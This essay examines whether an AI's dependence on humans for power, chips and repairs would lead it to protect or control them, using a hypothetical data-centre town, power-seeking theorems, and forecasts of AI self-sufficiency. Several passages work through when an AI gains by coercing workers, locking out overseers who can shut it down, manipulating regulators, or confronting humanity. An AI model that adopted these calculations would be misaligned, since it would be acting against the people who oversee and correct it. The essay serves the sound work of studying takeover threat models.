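# Does an AI's dependence on humans lead it to protect them or to control them?

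## The question, and what an agent can do with people it needs

AI systems depend on people for things such as chips, electricity, repairs and labour. Whether that dependence would lead a powerful AI to protect people or to control them is an open question in AI safety. Most of the tools for answering it come from economics, sociology and evolutionary biology, which have long studied how one party treats another that it needs. The English writer Samuel Butler gave the hopeful answer in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He imagined machines that had become humanity's superiors, and thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. People would feed the machines, mend them, deliver their young and build new machines out of the dead ones. He wrote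 that without humanity the machines would fare at least as badly as the British would if every other animal in Britain died and all contact with foreign countries stopped.

The conclusion does not follow, as Butler's own comparison shows. People depend on sheep, but they also pen, shear and eat them. Butler answered that machines could not eat people, since they would need people's service. But then treatment depends on what the stronger party needs, and even strong dependence alone tells us little about how the weaker party will be treated. Elsewhere in the letter to The Press, he described men "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, and he allowed that the dependence might end once machines could reproduce without help. He finished by calling for the destruction of every machine.

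*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several modern versions of this hope. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's care for one another to give them a lasting advantage over AI. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even beside an AI that is better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited, but he makes an exception if energy converts into computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Mohseni objects that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, so people may accept a peaceful deal and still end up worse off than before there was any AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026),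 which starts from Butler's sentence, finds that natural selection among AIs does not favour helping people merely because the AIs depend on them.

### A town that keeps a data centre running

Suppose an AI runs a data centre on the edge of a remote town, and the town's technicians maintain the equipment. They replace failed drives, clear the cooling pipes and test the backup generators. The AI sells computing and uses the proceeds to expand. It does not care about the technicians as people. Its final goal hardly matters, given instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as survival and resources. The example also doesn't require the AI to have an inner life. Saying that it "wants" something summarises what it reliably does, which is how Mohseni treats an AI's preferences.

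A supplier is a person or group that provides something the AI needs, such as the technicians or the distant firms that make the drives. The AI's dependence on its suppliers is the share of what it can achieve that it would lose if they stopped supplying it. The sociologist Emerson proposed in the classic analysis of dependence, *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about the goals the other can help or hinder, and falls with how easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. So the AI may badly need repairs and still depend very little on this town, if the next three towns are full of technicians looking for work.

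Mohseni measures dependence through its opposite, independence (θ), which is the fraction of its full output that an AI can produce without people. It ranges from 0, where the data centre shuts down without the town, to 1, where it loses no output. At θ = 0.3, the AI could maintain 30 per cent of its output alone, and the other 70 per cent depends on its dealings with the technicians.

Leverage is the power to make the AI worse off, by withholding what it needs or by imposing costs on it. Emerson equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A (P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>). If the data centre cannot run without repairs, the technicians have power over it, even if they have never gone on strike. Mohseni separately counts the power to do damage. The technicians could cut the fibre line or burn down the substation, which would hurt even an AI that had robots for every job. Once an AI can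 do without people, the ability to do such damage is their only remaining leverage, and it weakens in relative terms if the AI's output grows faster than the harm they can do.

An outside option is what a party gets if it leaves the relationship. A technician's might be a job in the nearest city, or nothing at all. The AI's is whatever it could do with robots and other crews. Each side has reasons to try to change both options. Emerson listed four ways a lopsided relationship can move back towards balance, and technicians in a weak position could try any of them. They can learn to want less of what the AI pays, find other employers, make the AI value their work more, or close off its other sources of labour, as a union does. An AI in the weaker position could try the same four, most obviously by building the robots.

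The last basic term is alignment, the degree to which an AI values what is good for people, regardless of what they supply. A well-aligned AI would keep treating the technicians well after they stopped being useful to it. The AI in the town has no alignment, so if it treats the technicians well, it must be because they are useful or because they could do damage.

### Five ways to keep a supply coming

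An agent that needs something from other people can respond in five ways.

- It can pay them. The AI offers wages, housing, a clinic, whatever makes the technicians prefer staying to leaving.
- It can protect them from things that would interrupt the supply. It builds a flood wall, pays for vaccines and hires guards against thieves. This costs the AI something, as pay does, but the technicians need not have asked for it and may have no say in it.
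- It can coerce them, which means making them accept terms they would refuse, by worsening what happens if they refuse. The AI might buy up the town's water supply and shut it off in any street that stops work.
- It can farm them, keeping the population alive and productive in order to take part of what it produces. Coercion may aim at nothing more than tonight's repairs. A farmer looks after a stock over many years, and so takes an interest in food, health, births and the training of the young. Mohseni points to domestication, in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care.
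- It can replace them, with robots, with other people, or with a redesigned data centre that seldom breaks. Mohseni gives the case of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work.

Companies face a milder form of this choice. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, review about three decades of research on how organisations deal with partners they cannot do without. A firm with a single supplier can look for a second one, form an alliance, offer the supplier a seat on its board or, in the extreme case, buy it. According to the theory, managers should choose the least constraining option that works, because each stronger option leaves the firm with less freedom. The theory's predictions have a mixed record. Much of the early evidence came from comparing whole industries and may not hold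 for single firms, and by the 1990s American companies rarely shared directors with their major suppliers.

The history of mergers is more relevant to an AI because it shows how much firms' choices depended on the law. Davis and Cobb report that while American antitrust law kept firms from buying their competitors and restricted other purchases, firms that wanted to expand bought unrelated businesses. When the government relaxed enforcement in the 1980s and deregulated industries in the 1990s, mergers between competitors came in waves. The firms had wanted to manage their dependence all along. In the same way, a company in a well-policed country cannot lock its supplier's staff into the building, however much it needs them. How much the AI in the town needs the technicians does not determine whether anyone could stop it from locking them in.

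An agent can also use several of the five responses at once. A fence around the town, with armed guards at the gate, keeps out a rival who would kidnap technicians and also stops the technicians from leaving. Meanwhile, the AI may pay them well and spend the rest of its income developing robots to take over their jobs.

Some ants treat aphids in a similarly mixed way. *Lasius flavus ants protect root aphid eggs from predators and pathogens* (2025) describes how ants fight off the aphids' predators and guard them against disease, and in return drink honeydew, a sugary liquid that the aphids secrete. In *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal* (2007), Tom Oliver of Imperial College London and his colleagues reported that aphids walked more slowly when exposed to chemicals that ants leave behind, and that the ants hindered them from leaving a patch that no longer suited them. Oliver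 mentioned in Live Science's *Ants Corral and Tranquilize Victims* that ants have also eaten some of their own aphids.

He and his colleagues were cautious about interpreting the slow walking. If aphids walk away mainly to escape enemies, the chemicals may signal that ants are nearby to guard them, and staying put benefits the aphids. If they walk away mainly to avoid crowding, the ants may be harming them. Ants do not plan, so we can't infer from them how likely an AI is to behave this way. But the case does show that protection and confinement can serve the same need in the same relationship, and that even a close observer may struggle to tell which one a given act is.

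### What "protecting humans" can mean

"Protecting humans" can mean three things: maintaining the supply of human help, so that somebody replaces failed drives; keeping people alive; and leaving them free and well off. Dependence gives an AI a direct reason to do only the first. It gives the AI a reason to do the other two only when the supply of help requires them.

An AI that needs human technicians has more reason to keep them alive if they are hard to replace. If repairs call for ten years of training and only the present crew has it, the AI loses a great deal with every technician who dies. If recruits are plentiful and learn the work in a week, it can work the present crew until they collapse and lose almost nothing. In both cases, its need for repairs gives it no reason to look after the sick, the retired, or the people in the next valley who do no repairs. That need gives it a reason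 to look after children only if it expects to need technicians in twenty years.

Butler separated survival from freedom in *Erewhon* (1872). In the chapter *The Machines* (Standard Ebooks edition), a fictional author describes his opponents' reassuring view. They say that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us", that slaves are tolerably happy under good masters, and that nobody need worry about human happiness as long as people remain useful to the machines. The fictional author rejects this and wants three centuries of inventions destroyed. His opponents have a point about survival, since a master who needs servants needs them alive. Their claim about happiness is much weaker, because it holds only where misery would reduce the work, and only while the work is useful.

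Mohseni judges whether people are well off by comparing their condition with what it was before the AI existed. This is a stricter test than asking whether they would rather keep the present arrangement than lose it. If the AI has bought up every other employer in the district, for example, the technicians may want to keep jobs they would once have turned down.

Sometimes an AI's dependence leads to all three kinds of protection. If the repairs take judgement that nobody can supervise, and the technicians can leave for the city whenever they like, then the easiest way for the AI to keep its supply may well be to keep them alive, free and content. We can find out whether a particular dependence has this effect by answering a series of factual questions, which are best taken in order because the earlier answers affect the later ones.

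1. What does the AI need, and from whom? "People" is too coarse an answer. It may need a handful of engineers whom nobody else could stand in for, or any healthy adult, and it may need them for a year or for good.
2. What would a bargain give the suppliers? That depends on what each side would be left with if they failed to agree, including any damage they could do to each other.
3. Can either side hold the other up, that is, demand better terms from a partner who has already made an investment that is worth little without them? The technicians may have bought houses that only this data centre gives any value to. The AI may have built a cooling system that only they can mend.
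4. Does force cost the AI less than pay? The price of force includes the guards, the sabotage and the careless work.
5. Would the AI farm the population? If so, how much of its output would the AI take, and how much would it leave so that the population stays productive?
6. When would the AI replace the people it needs? A date that both sides can see coming may change how they behave long before it arrives.
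7. What does competition among AIs select for? An AI that treats its town well may lose its customers to one that spends less on its own.

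## Why needing people gives a reason both to protect and to control them

An AI that does not care about the technicians still has reasons to protect and control them. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form, which includes the prediction that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such widely useful means. His list is close to Omohundro's but adds better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file tax returns because trouble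 over taxes would interfere with almost everything else they want, but few feel a drive to file.

Bostrom noted that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The technicians in the data-centre town are both a resource and a threat, because they do the repairs and could stop. Bostrom also pointed out a weakness in relying on people's usefulness to keep them safe. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour would change at once.

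### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of part of Bostrom's informal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, which the agent collects as it moves from state to state. The discount factor δ is the weight the agent gives a reward one period later, relative to one now.

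The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, δ) = (1 − δ)/δ × E[V\*(s, δ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as δ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off machine stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. A machine that can choose which of two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

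The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and the right-hand path offers a copy of everything on the left plus something extra. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, and other reward functions may favour right without having a counterpart that favours left. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown usually leads to a single permanent state, so for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

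The theorems apply to agents that act optimally, in finite worlds with enough symmetry for the swap to work. They don't show that such agents harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. This is the question in the town, where the AI's options depend on other people.

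### When the resource can refuse

An AI that relies on human technicians gains from anything that keeps them able to work. A technician falling ill is much the same problem for the AI as a cooling pump breaking. But technicians can also decide not to come to work, so the AI gains again if they lose the power to refuse.

The second gain follows from a simple definition of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent could bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. An AI that could compel technicians to make repairs could also let them come and go as they pleased, so if compulsion took no resources and had no side effects, the ability to compel them would only add to the AI's options. Tarsney proves that an agent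 with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, and would want infrastructure that does not depend on people at all.

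But compulsion isn't free. Suppose the data centre produces 100 units a year when the repairs get done and 30 when they don't, so that θ = 0.3. In any year there is a 10 per cent chance that a flood stops the work. There is also some chance that the technicians walk out, and for simplicity the two never happen in the same year. A flood wall costs 4 units a year and removes the first risk. Fences, guards and surveillance cost 10 and remove the second. The AI chooses first, and then chance decides what kind of year it gets:

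- **Do nothing.** A flood or a walkout leaves 30 units; any other year brings 100.
- **Build the wall.** A walkout leaves 26; any other year brings 96.
- **Control the technicians.** A flood leaves 20; any other year brings 90.
- **Do both.** Every year brings 86.

The best choice depends on how likely a walkout is.

| The AI's choice | Average output if a walkout has a 2% chance | Average output if a walkout has a 30% chance |
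|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 91.6 | 72 |
| Build the wall | **94.6** | 75 |
| Control the technicians | 83 | 83 |
| Do both | 86 | **86** |

The AI needs its technicians equally whether they are reliable or restless, and it protects them either way. It locks them in only if they are restless, and otherwise leaves them alone.

Let Y be full output, f the chance of a flood and w the chance of a walkout. Before subtracting costs, the wall is worth (1 − θ)fY and control is worth (1 − θ)wY. Both values are multiplied by 1 − θ, the AI's dependence on people. Greater dependence therefore strengthens the AI's reasons to protect people and to control them in the same proportion, without favouring either.

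The more likely people are to walk out, the more control can be worth to the AI, but the AI will seek control only if it costs less than it is worth. At a 30 per cent chance of a walkout, control is worth 21 units, so the AI would not seek it at a cost of 25. It would also forgo control if it could prevent walkouts for less. If 6 units of extra pay brought the chance back down to 2 per cent, the AI would build the wall and raise wages, averaging 88.6 units, which is more than the 86 it gets from building both the wall and the fence. Forced labour also has costs that the flat charge of 10 for control leaves out, such as careless work.

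If robots raised θ to 0.8, a stoppage would lose only 20 units. The wall would then save 2 units at the expense of 4, and control would save at most 6 at the expense of 10. An AI that barely needs the technicians has little reason to protect them from flooding or to confine them for the sake of repairs. It may still have a reason to control anyone who can switch it off.

### Human override as a cost

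People can interfere with an AI without supplying it with anything. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this power as something that reduces how much an AI can expect to achieve of almost any goal. Let X\* be how much of its goal the AI could expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the loss it expects if they do. The AI can then expect X\* − d, where d = vL. This expression has the same form whatever the goal is. An AI that calculates pi and one that sells computing both lose if somebody stops them halfway, so both would do better, other things equal, if people were less likely to intervene.

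The argument applies only to an AI that sees no benefit in being corrected, one whose goal Clark calls settled. Suppose a technician refuses to restart an overheating pump and so saves the building. An AI that expects such refusals to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them possible, and d may even be negative. Unlike the walkouts in the table, which were pure loss, real refusals may have some benefit.

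Even when d is positive, the AI may be better off accepting it. Clark compares complying with three alternatives: becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing them. By removing humanity, the AI would avoid d but lose S, everything that people supply, for a net gain of d − S. Suppose the data-centre AI could expect 100 units, has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down and losing all 100, and would lose 70 without human help. Removing everyone would produce a net change of 10 − 70 = −60, even if the attempt took no resources and were certain to succeed. The strongest argument for dependence as a safeguard is that an AI of this kind has no reason to get rid of people while S is larger than d.

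The protection does not extend to everyone. The supply comes from the population at large, but a small group of operators, company staff and regulators holds the power to intervene. If three directors can shut down the data centre but do no repairs, the AI avoids most of d and gives up almost nothing by locking them out. Its dependence on the technicians gives it no reason to respect the directors' authority.

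Clark finds the same gap in an AI that does care about human welfare. Such an AI would defeat its own purpose by killing people, but it might still manipulate its overseers. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ around 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, then the harm is at most about 2.5 millionths of total welfare. The goal alone would give the AI reason to avoid manipulation only when it stood to gain less than that. This result fails if unaccountable rule harms everyone who lives under it, as many philosophers believe.

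Companies and employees face a similar calculation with the people who have authority over them, and Clark points out that they almost never try to remove those people. Instead, they make themselves indispensable, lobby, and win over their regulators. This seems a better guide to a dependent AI than stories of extermination, though the comparison makes the AI look safer than it may be, because an AI might succeed in removing people where a company would fail. Clark's argument also shows only that the incentive exists, not how large it is. And it compares the alternatives at a single moment, while an AI could spend years reducing S and then compare them again.

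Part of the argument assumes that an AI would want to keep its present goal. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the AI need not mind people rewriting its goal, but it would still lose output whenever people switched it off or refused to repair it.

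### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns r in every period that it runs. While people remain in charge, they shut it down for good with probability p in each period. It can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-off cost C. Confrontation pays if

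−C + δr/(1 − δ) > r/(1 − δ(1 − p))

The left side is the value of running for ever after a takeover, minus the losses from the takeover. The right side is the value of carrying on under the threat of shutdown. For a patient AI facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period (r = 1, δ = 0.99, p = 0.01), the two streams of reward are worth 99 and 50.25. It would therefore choose confrontation if the losses came to less than 48.75 periods of reward. An impatient AI with δ = 0.5 would not fight even if the risk were 50 per cent in each period and fighting caused no losses.

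Saklakov adds that when the AI stands to gain from confrontation, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who understood its position would shut it down first. Their readiness to do so would raise p, which would give the AI even more reason to act early.

These figures assume that the takeover always succeeds and that the AI goes on earning r afterwards, as if people had contributed nothing. The second assumption fails for the AI in the town, because if the takeover killed the technicians, the AI would keep only the share θ of its output. At θ = 0.3 the 99 falls to 29.7, which is below 50.25, so the AI would be worse off even if the confrontation itself lost it no reward. It would have to be able to produce about 51 per cent of its output alone before it could gain by killing them. Suppose instead that it takes control and keeps the technicians at work, with force lowering output to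 80 per cent. The stream is then worth 79.2, and the AI gains if the confrontation loses it less than about 29 periods of reward. In this model, an AI with θ = 0.3 therefore has a reason to keep the technicians alive but can still gain by controlling them.

### How far the doubts reach

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can support predictions like these. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow explains that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take. Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue something because it would help them, and this inference fails whenever pursuing it would take more than it is worth. The objection is correct, and the table includes an example. Control over reliable technicians would be worth 1.4 units to the AI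 but would take 10 units to achieve, so the AI leaves them free.

Gallow also asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources, but he does find biases towards keeping one's desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last two can favour different ways of treating people. Confining the technicians leaves less to chance, but letting the townspeople live freely may give the AI more choices later. In a discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader raised a case in which these biases conflict, and Gallow replied that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". But random desires are a poor model for an AI that a company has trained to run a data centre. If we know that output serves the AI's goal, we already know that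 refusals hinder that goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often confuse: power would help many agents, many agents would pursue it, and many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The AI in the town has no such values, so this argument does not help its technicians. The argument is more relevant to whether anyone will build such an AI. Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. But a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it would run a data centre.

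His criticism of the theorems is stronger. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep in different ways, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If we believe that, the danger is easy to avoid. If we think a real agent would see hardly any difference between Dreamland and shutdown, we can't predict much about its behaviour by counting states. Thorstad adds that an agent follows its own values, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. We therefore can't use the theorems to judge how likely an AI is to seek power. These objections don't affect the calculation for the town, because it starts from a known need and doesn't count goals.

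Tarsney thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence but raises a different problem. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so often neither option gives more power than the other. For example, guards may guarantee routine repairs but end the inventive ones that technicians make only when they want to. Whether the AI gains or loses power then depends on which repairs its goal requires. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because that much power would leave open nearly every possibility that their other choices would.

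The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion by listing what an AI would have to weigh. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. It must also weigh its chance of success, how bad failure would be, any aversion it has to the methods, and how much better success would be than its best peaceful alternative. If takeover is easy and many routes lead to it, even a slight preference for the result may be enough, but all of these factors matter when takeover is hard. In Saklakov's example, if a failed takeover ends in permanent shutdown, with δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the AI needs about a 51 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile even when trying sacrifices no reward, and about 71 per cent when it sacrifices 20 periods of reward.

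Those odds are for seizing control of everyone who could shut the AI down. Carlsmith's comparison also applies to smaller bids for power. An AI with no chance of controlling all those people might still be able to buy, for example, the only road out of a town cheaply.

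## Finding out what an AI needs from people, and for how long

In the data-centre town, the technicians' work accounted for 70 per cent of the AI's output. For a real AI, somebody has to work that figure out. A good way to start is to list what the AI gets from people, who supplies each thing, how long the AI could carry on without it, and what a substitute would require. The table does this, with rough times, for a large AI of 2026 that runs in ordinary data centres.

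| Input | Who supplies it | How long the AI lasts without it | What a substitute would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station and grid workers | Days or weeks, unless it has its own supply | Solar panels and batteries, and something to maintain them |
| Repairs | Technicians on site and the makers of the equipment | Months, with output falling all the time | Robots that can find and swap failed parts |
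| Chips | A few firms at each step, in several countries | Years | A new chip industry, or a much simpler way to make chips |
| Mined materials | Miners and hauliers in many countries | Until stocks run out, though existing chips keep working | Robots at every mine, or different materials |
| Tacit skill (know-how that nobody has written down) | Individual engineers and technicians | Until something breaks in a way the manuals don't cover | Training on the work itself, or trial and error |
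| Legal permission | Governments, courts and regulators | Until somebody enforces an order to stop | Another country's permission, or weaker enforcement |

An AI is in serious trouble if it loses something it needs and a substitute would take longer to arrive than the AI can last without it. A week's strike by chipmakers would hardly affect it this year, whereas a week's strike by grid operators could stop it on the first day. But the AI could buy generators within months, and nobody could build a second chip industry that fast.

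Unlike the other inputs, legal permission is necessary only while somebody can enforce the law. If everyone died, the AI would run short of chips but would no longer need a permit.

### How long the hardware lasts

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, probably last longer than the three years that many people believe is their maximum. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the three-year figure to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google architect, and found better evidence for longer lifespans in data from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled cages, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on a GPU's position in the cage.

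The data scientist David Bader is more pessimistic. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), he estimates that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year. If that rate stayed constant, about half the chips would still work after seven years and 15 per cent after twenty.

Companies often scrap chips before they wear out. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. But an AI that could get no new chips would keep using the old ones, so how long it could survive depends on their physical lifespan.

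The rest of the machine may fail first. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure put a machine permanently out of use, half the machines would be lost in about 14 months to three years. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which draws on two and a half years of error records from one large system, estimates that operators need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. At IBM's rates, 20 per cent extra would keep an AI at full output for three and a half to nine months without repairs. The AI could extend that time by taking parts from broken machines, if it had a way to do the physical work.

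### What machines already do, and what people still do

Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces, but they still need people. In Samsung's plants, machines already do much of the moving of silicon wafers between steps, while people maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026) reports that the company has set up a robotics team to automate such work, and plans to evaluate robots in 2027 and put them into its plants from 2028. Wang expects robots to take over routine maintenance first (*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, 2026). Samsung reportedly wants unmanned plants by 2030, and *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links this target to a dispute over bonuses.

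Data centres are at a similar stage. Meta is testing robots that switch equipment off and on and connect network cables, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. The estimate in the article's headline, that the robots could replace up to 80 per cent of the human workload, comes from one worried employee.

The number of general-purpose robots is growing quickly from a very small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, since most of them couldn't do much useful work. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collects counts for the first half of 2026 alone, which range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers.

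Robots also depend on suppliers. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Factories able to make 10 million a year would take some 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. An AI that replaces its technicians with robots therefore still depends on the people who make the robots and their parts.

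### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

If the table is roughly right, an AI that killed everyone today would not last long. Heninger made this argument for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger agreed that humanity would lose such a conflict but argued that the AI would not win it either, because the power stations would stop, the GPUs would wear out in five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones. Much of the chipmaking knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

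Heninger allows that an AI might work everything out for itself, but says it could not be confident without practice and would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn each job. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

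The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs, until it has learned those skills itself. Heninger thinks this would be hard because the AI would need so many people, spread across the world. Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. Such an AI probably has no long-term goals, so it has less reason to seize the world's resources. But he concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI might do the same.

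On the forum LessWrong, readers replied to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). One pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone at once would probably foresee the problem and make itself independent first. Another suggested that it could keep a fraction of humanity at work, find a simpler way to make chips, or rely on automated industry for years while learning to repair it. That reader expected the route to self-sufficiency needing the least time and resources to include keeping some people around, possibly for generations. The reader accepted most of Heninger's premises, but in this scenario dependence would not protect most of humanity. A third reader imagined an AI that seizes the data centres without thinking ahead, and discovers only later that nobody is left to do the maintenance. Its dependence on people would not deter such an AI,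 because it would not have considered that dependence before acting.

A more ambitious reply is that the AI could keep running on what people left behind. Suppose everyone died and left one AI, as clever as a great mathematician, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It wouldn't need the grid, because the panel could last for 30 years. The robots could repair each other and gather chips and panels, first from houses and later from data centres, to run more copies of the AI. The AI also wouldn't have to rebuild today's chip industry, which people designed to be cheap rather than simple. It could use electron beams to draw circuits directly onto wafers. This is far too slow for commercial production, but an AI with decades to spare could build millions of the machines. If it started with 100 million chips and 9 per cent failed each year, 15 million would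 still work after two decades.

This reply assumes that a very capable AI can run on scavenged parts and that its robots can keep each other going. Neither is true of the leading models of 2026, which run on many linked chips in data centres and would lose power soon after the grid failed, so Heninger's conclusion holds for them. But an AI that met both conditions could survive without people before it could run a modern chip factory. It would only have to keep running until it learned to make some kind of chip, and its existing stock of chips could give it twenty years to do so.

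### Self-sufficient AI, and when it might arrive

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone that makes this question precise, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to mine quartz, make it into wafers and then chips, construct buildings and power stations, and eventually invent new technology as old resources ran out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

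By this definition, an AI that could run a power station doesn't count as self-sufficient while people still run the power stations. If all the people died, it might not have the robots in place to take over in time. People often treat what an AI could do as if it were already doing it. Samsung's maintenance robots, for instance, don't reduce the company's need for engineers until the robots are working in its plants. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to close quickly, because AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the ability.

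A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three stages on the way. At "adequacy", AIs can barely produce something in a sector without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She thinks that AI research is already close to adequacy, but that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall to zero without people.

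People's share of the work is a poor guide to how much depends on them, as her farming example shows. Without machines, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but without farmers they would fall to nothing, because the machines need people to run them. Similarly, if robots did 90 per cent of the tasks in a chip factory and people did the rest, losing the people could stop all production.

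In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra discussed her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet because their brains aren't good enough, and she expects broad training to fix that, as it did for writing and coding. Lee thinks their hands and sense of touch fall far short of people's, and that they break down too often. A human body can work for decades, so a robot that has to return to the factory every week for a new elbow motor can't replace it. About six years earlier, he wrote that one company's pavement delivery robots seemed about to spread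 everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. Even with a good prototype, he expects building the necessary 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

Lee also gives more weight to tacit skill. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also allows for the possibility that a superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work to create tiny machines that copy themselves. This possibility explains part of the gap between their forecasts, and it is hard to assess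 using factory statistics.

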